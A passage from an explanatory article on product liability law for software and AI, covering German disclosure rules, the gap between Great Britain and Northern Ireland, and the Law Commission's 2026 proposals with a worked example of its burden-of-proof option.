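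According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), the German act helps claimants by letting courts order disclosure from third parties as well as defendants. It also helps defendants by letting courts appoint an expert to examine source code or training data without first showing it to the other side. In the triage case, the court could order the hospital to produce its records even if nobody had sued it. But a third party can refuse to reveal its own trade secrets, and its refusal creates no presumption of defect. The family would therefore do well to sue the supplier of the language model together with the provider, since the supplier would risk that presumption if it refused disclosure as a defendant.

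### The British proposal

The Directive does not apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still reflects the 1985 rules. Northern Ireland has to adopt the Directive under its post-Brexit arrangements but had reported no significant progress by September, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). A patient in Belfast could therefore have stronger rights against the same software company than a patient in Glasgow.

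On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reform in England and Wales, published provisional proposals that would close most of this gap. According to its *Product liability* page, software and AI systems would count as products however customers receive them. So would design features of social media, which the Directive does not expressly mention. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) adds that the consultation also asks about AI models, separately from the systems built on them. The answer would matter to anyone suing a supplier whose model changed. The development-risk defence would remain, with changes to suit digital products.

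The most original proposal is for cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) says the defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50% and open to adjustment, or contest it and bear the burden of disproving it.

Suppose a family's claim is worth £100,000 and only the defect is in dispute. A provider that thinks it has a 30% chance of disproving the defect would expect to pay £70,000 plus legal fees if it fought, so it would accept and pay about £50,000. The family would be paid sooner and with less risk, but would get less than its evidence was worth. A family with a weak case would do better than at trial, unless the provider was confident enough to fight. Compared with the EU's presumption, this splits the cost of uncertainty between the two sides but undercompensates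 people with good claims.

The consultation closes on 14 January 2027. The Law Commission expects to make its final recommendations late that year, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.
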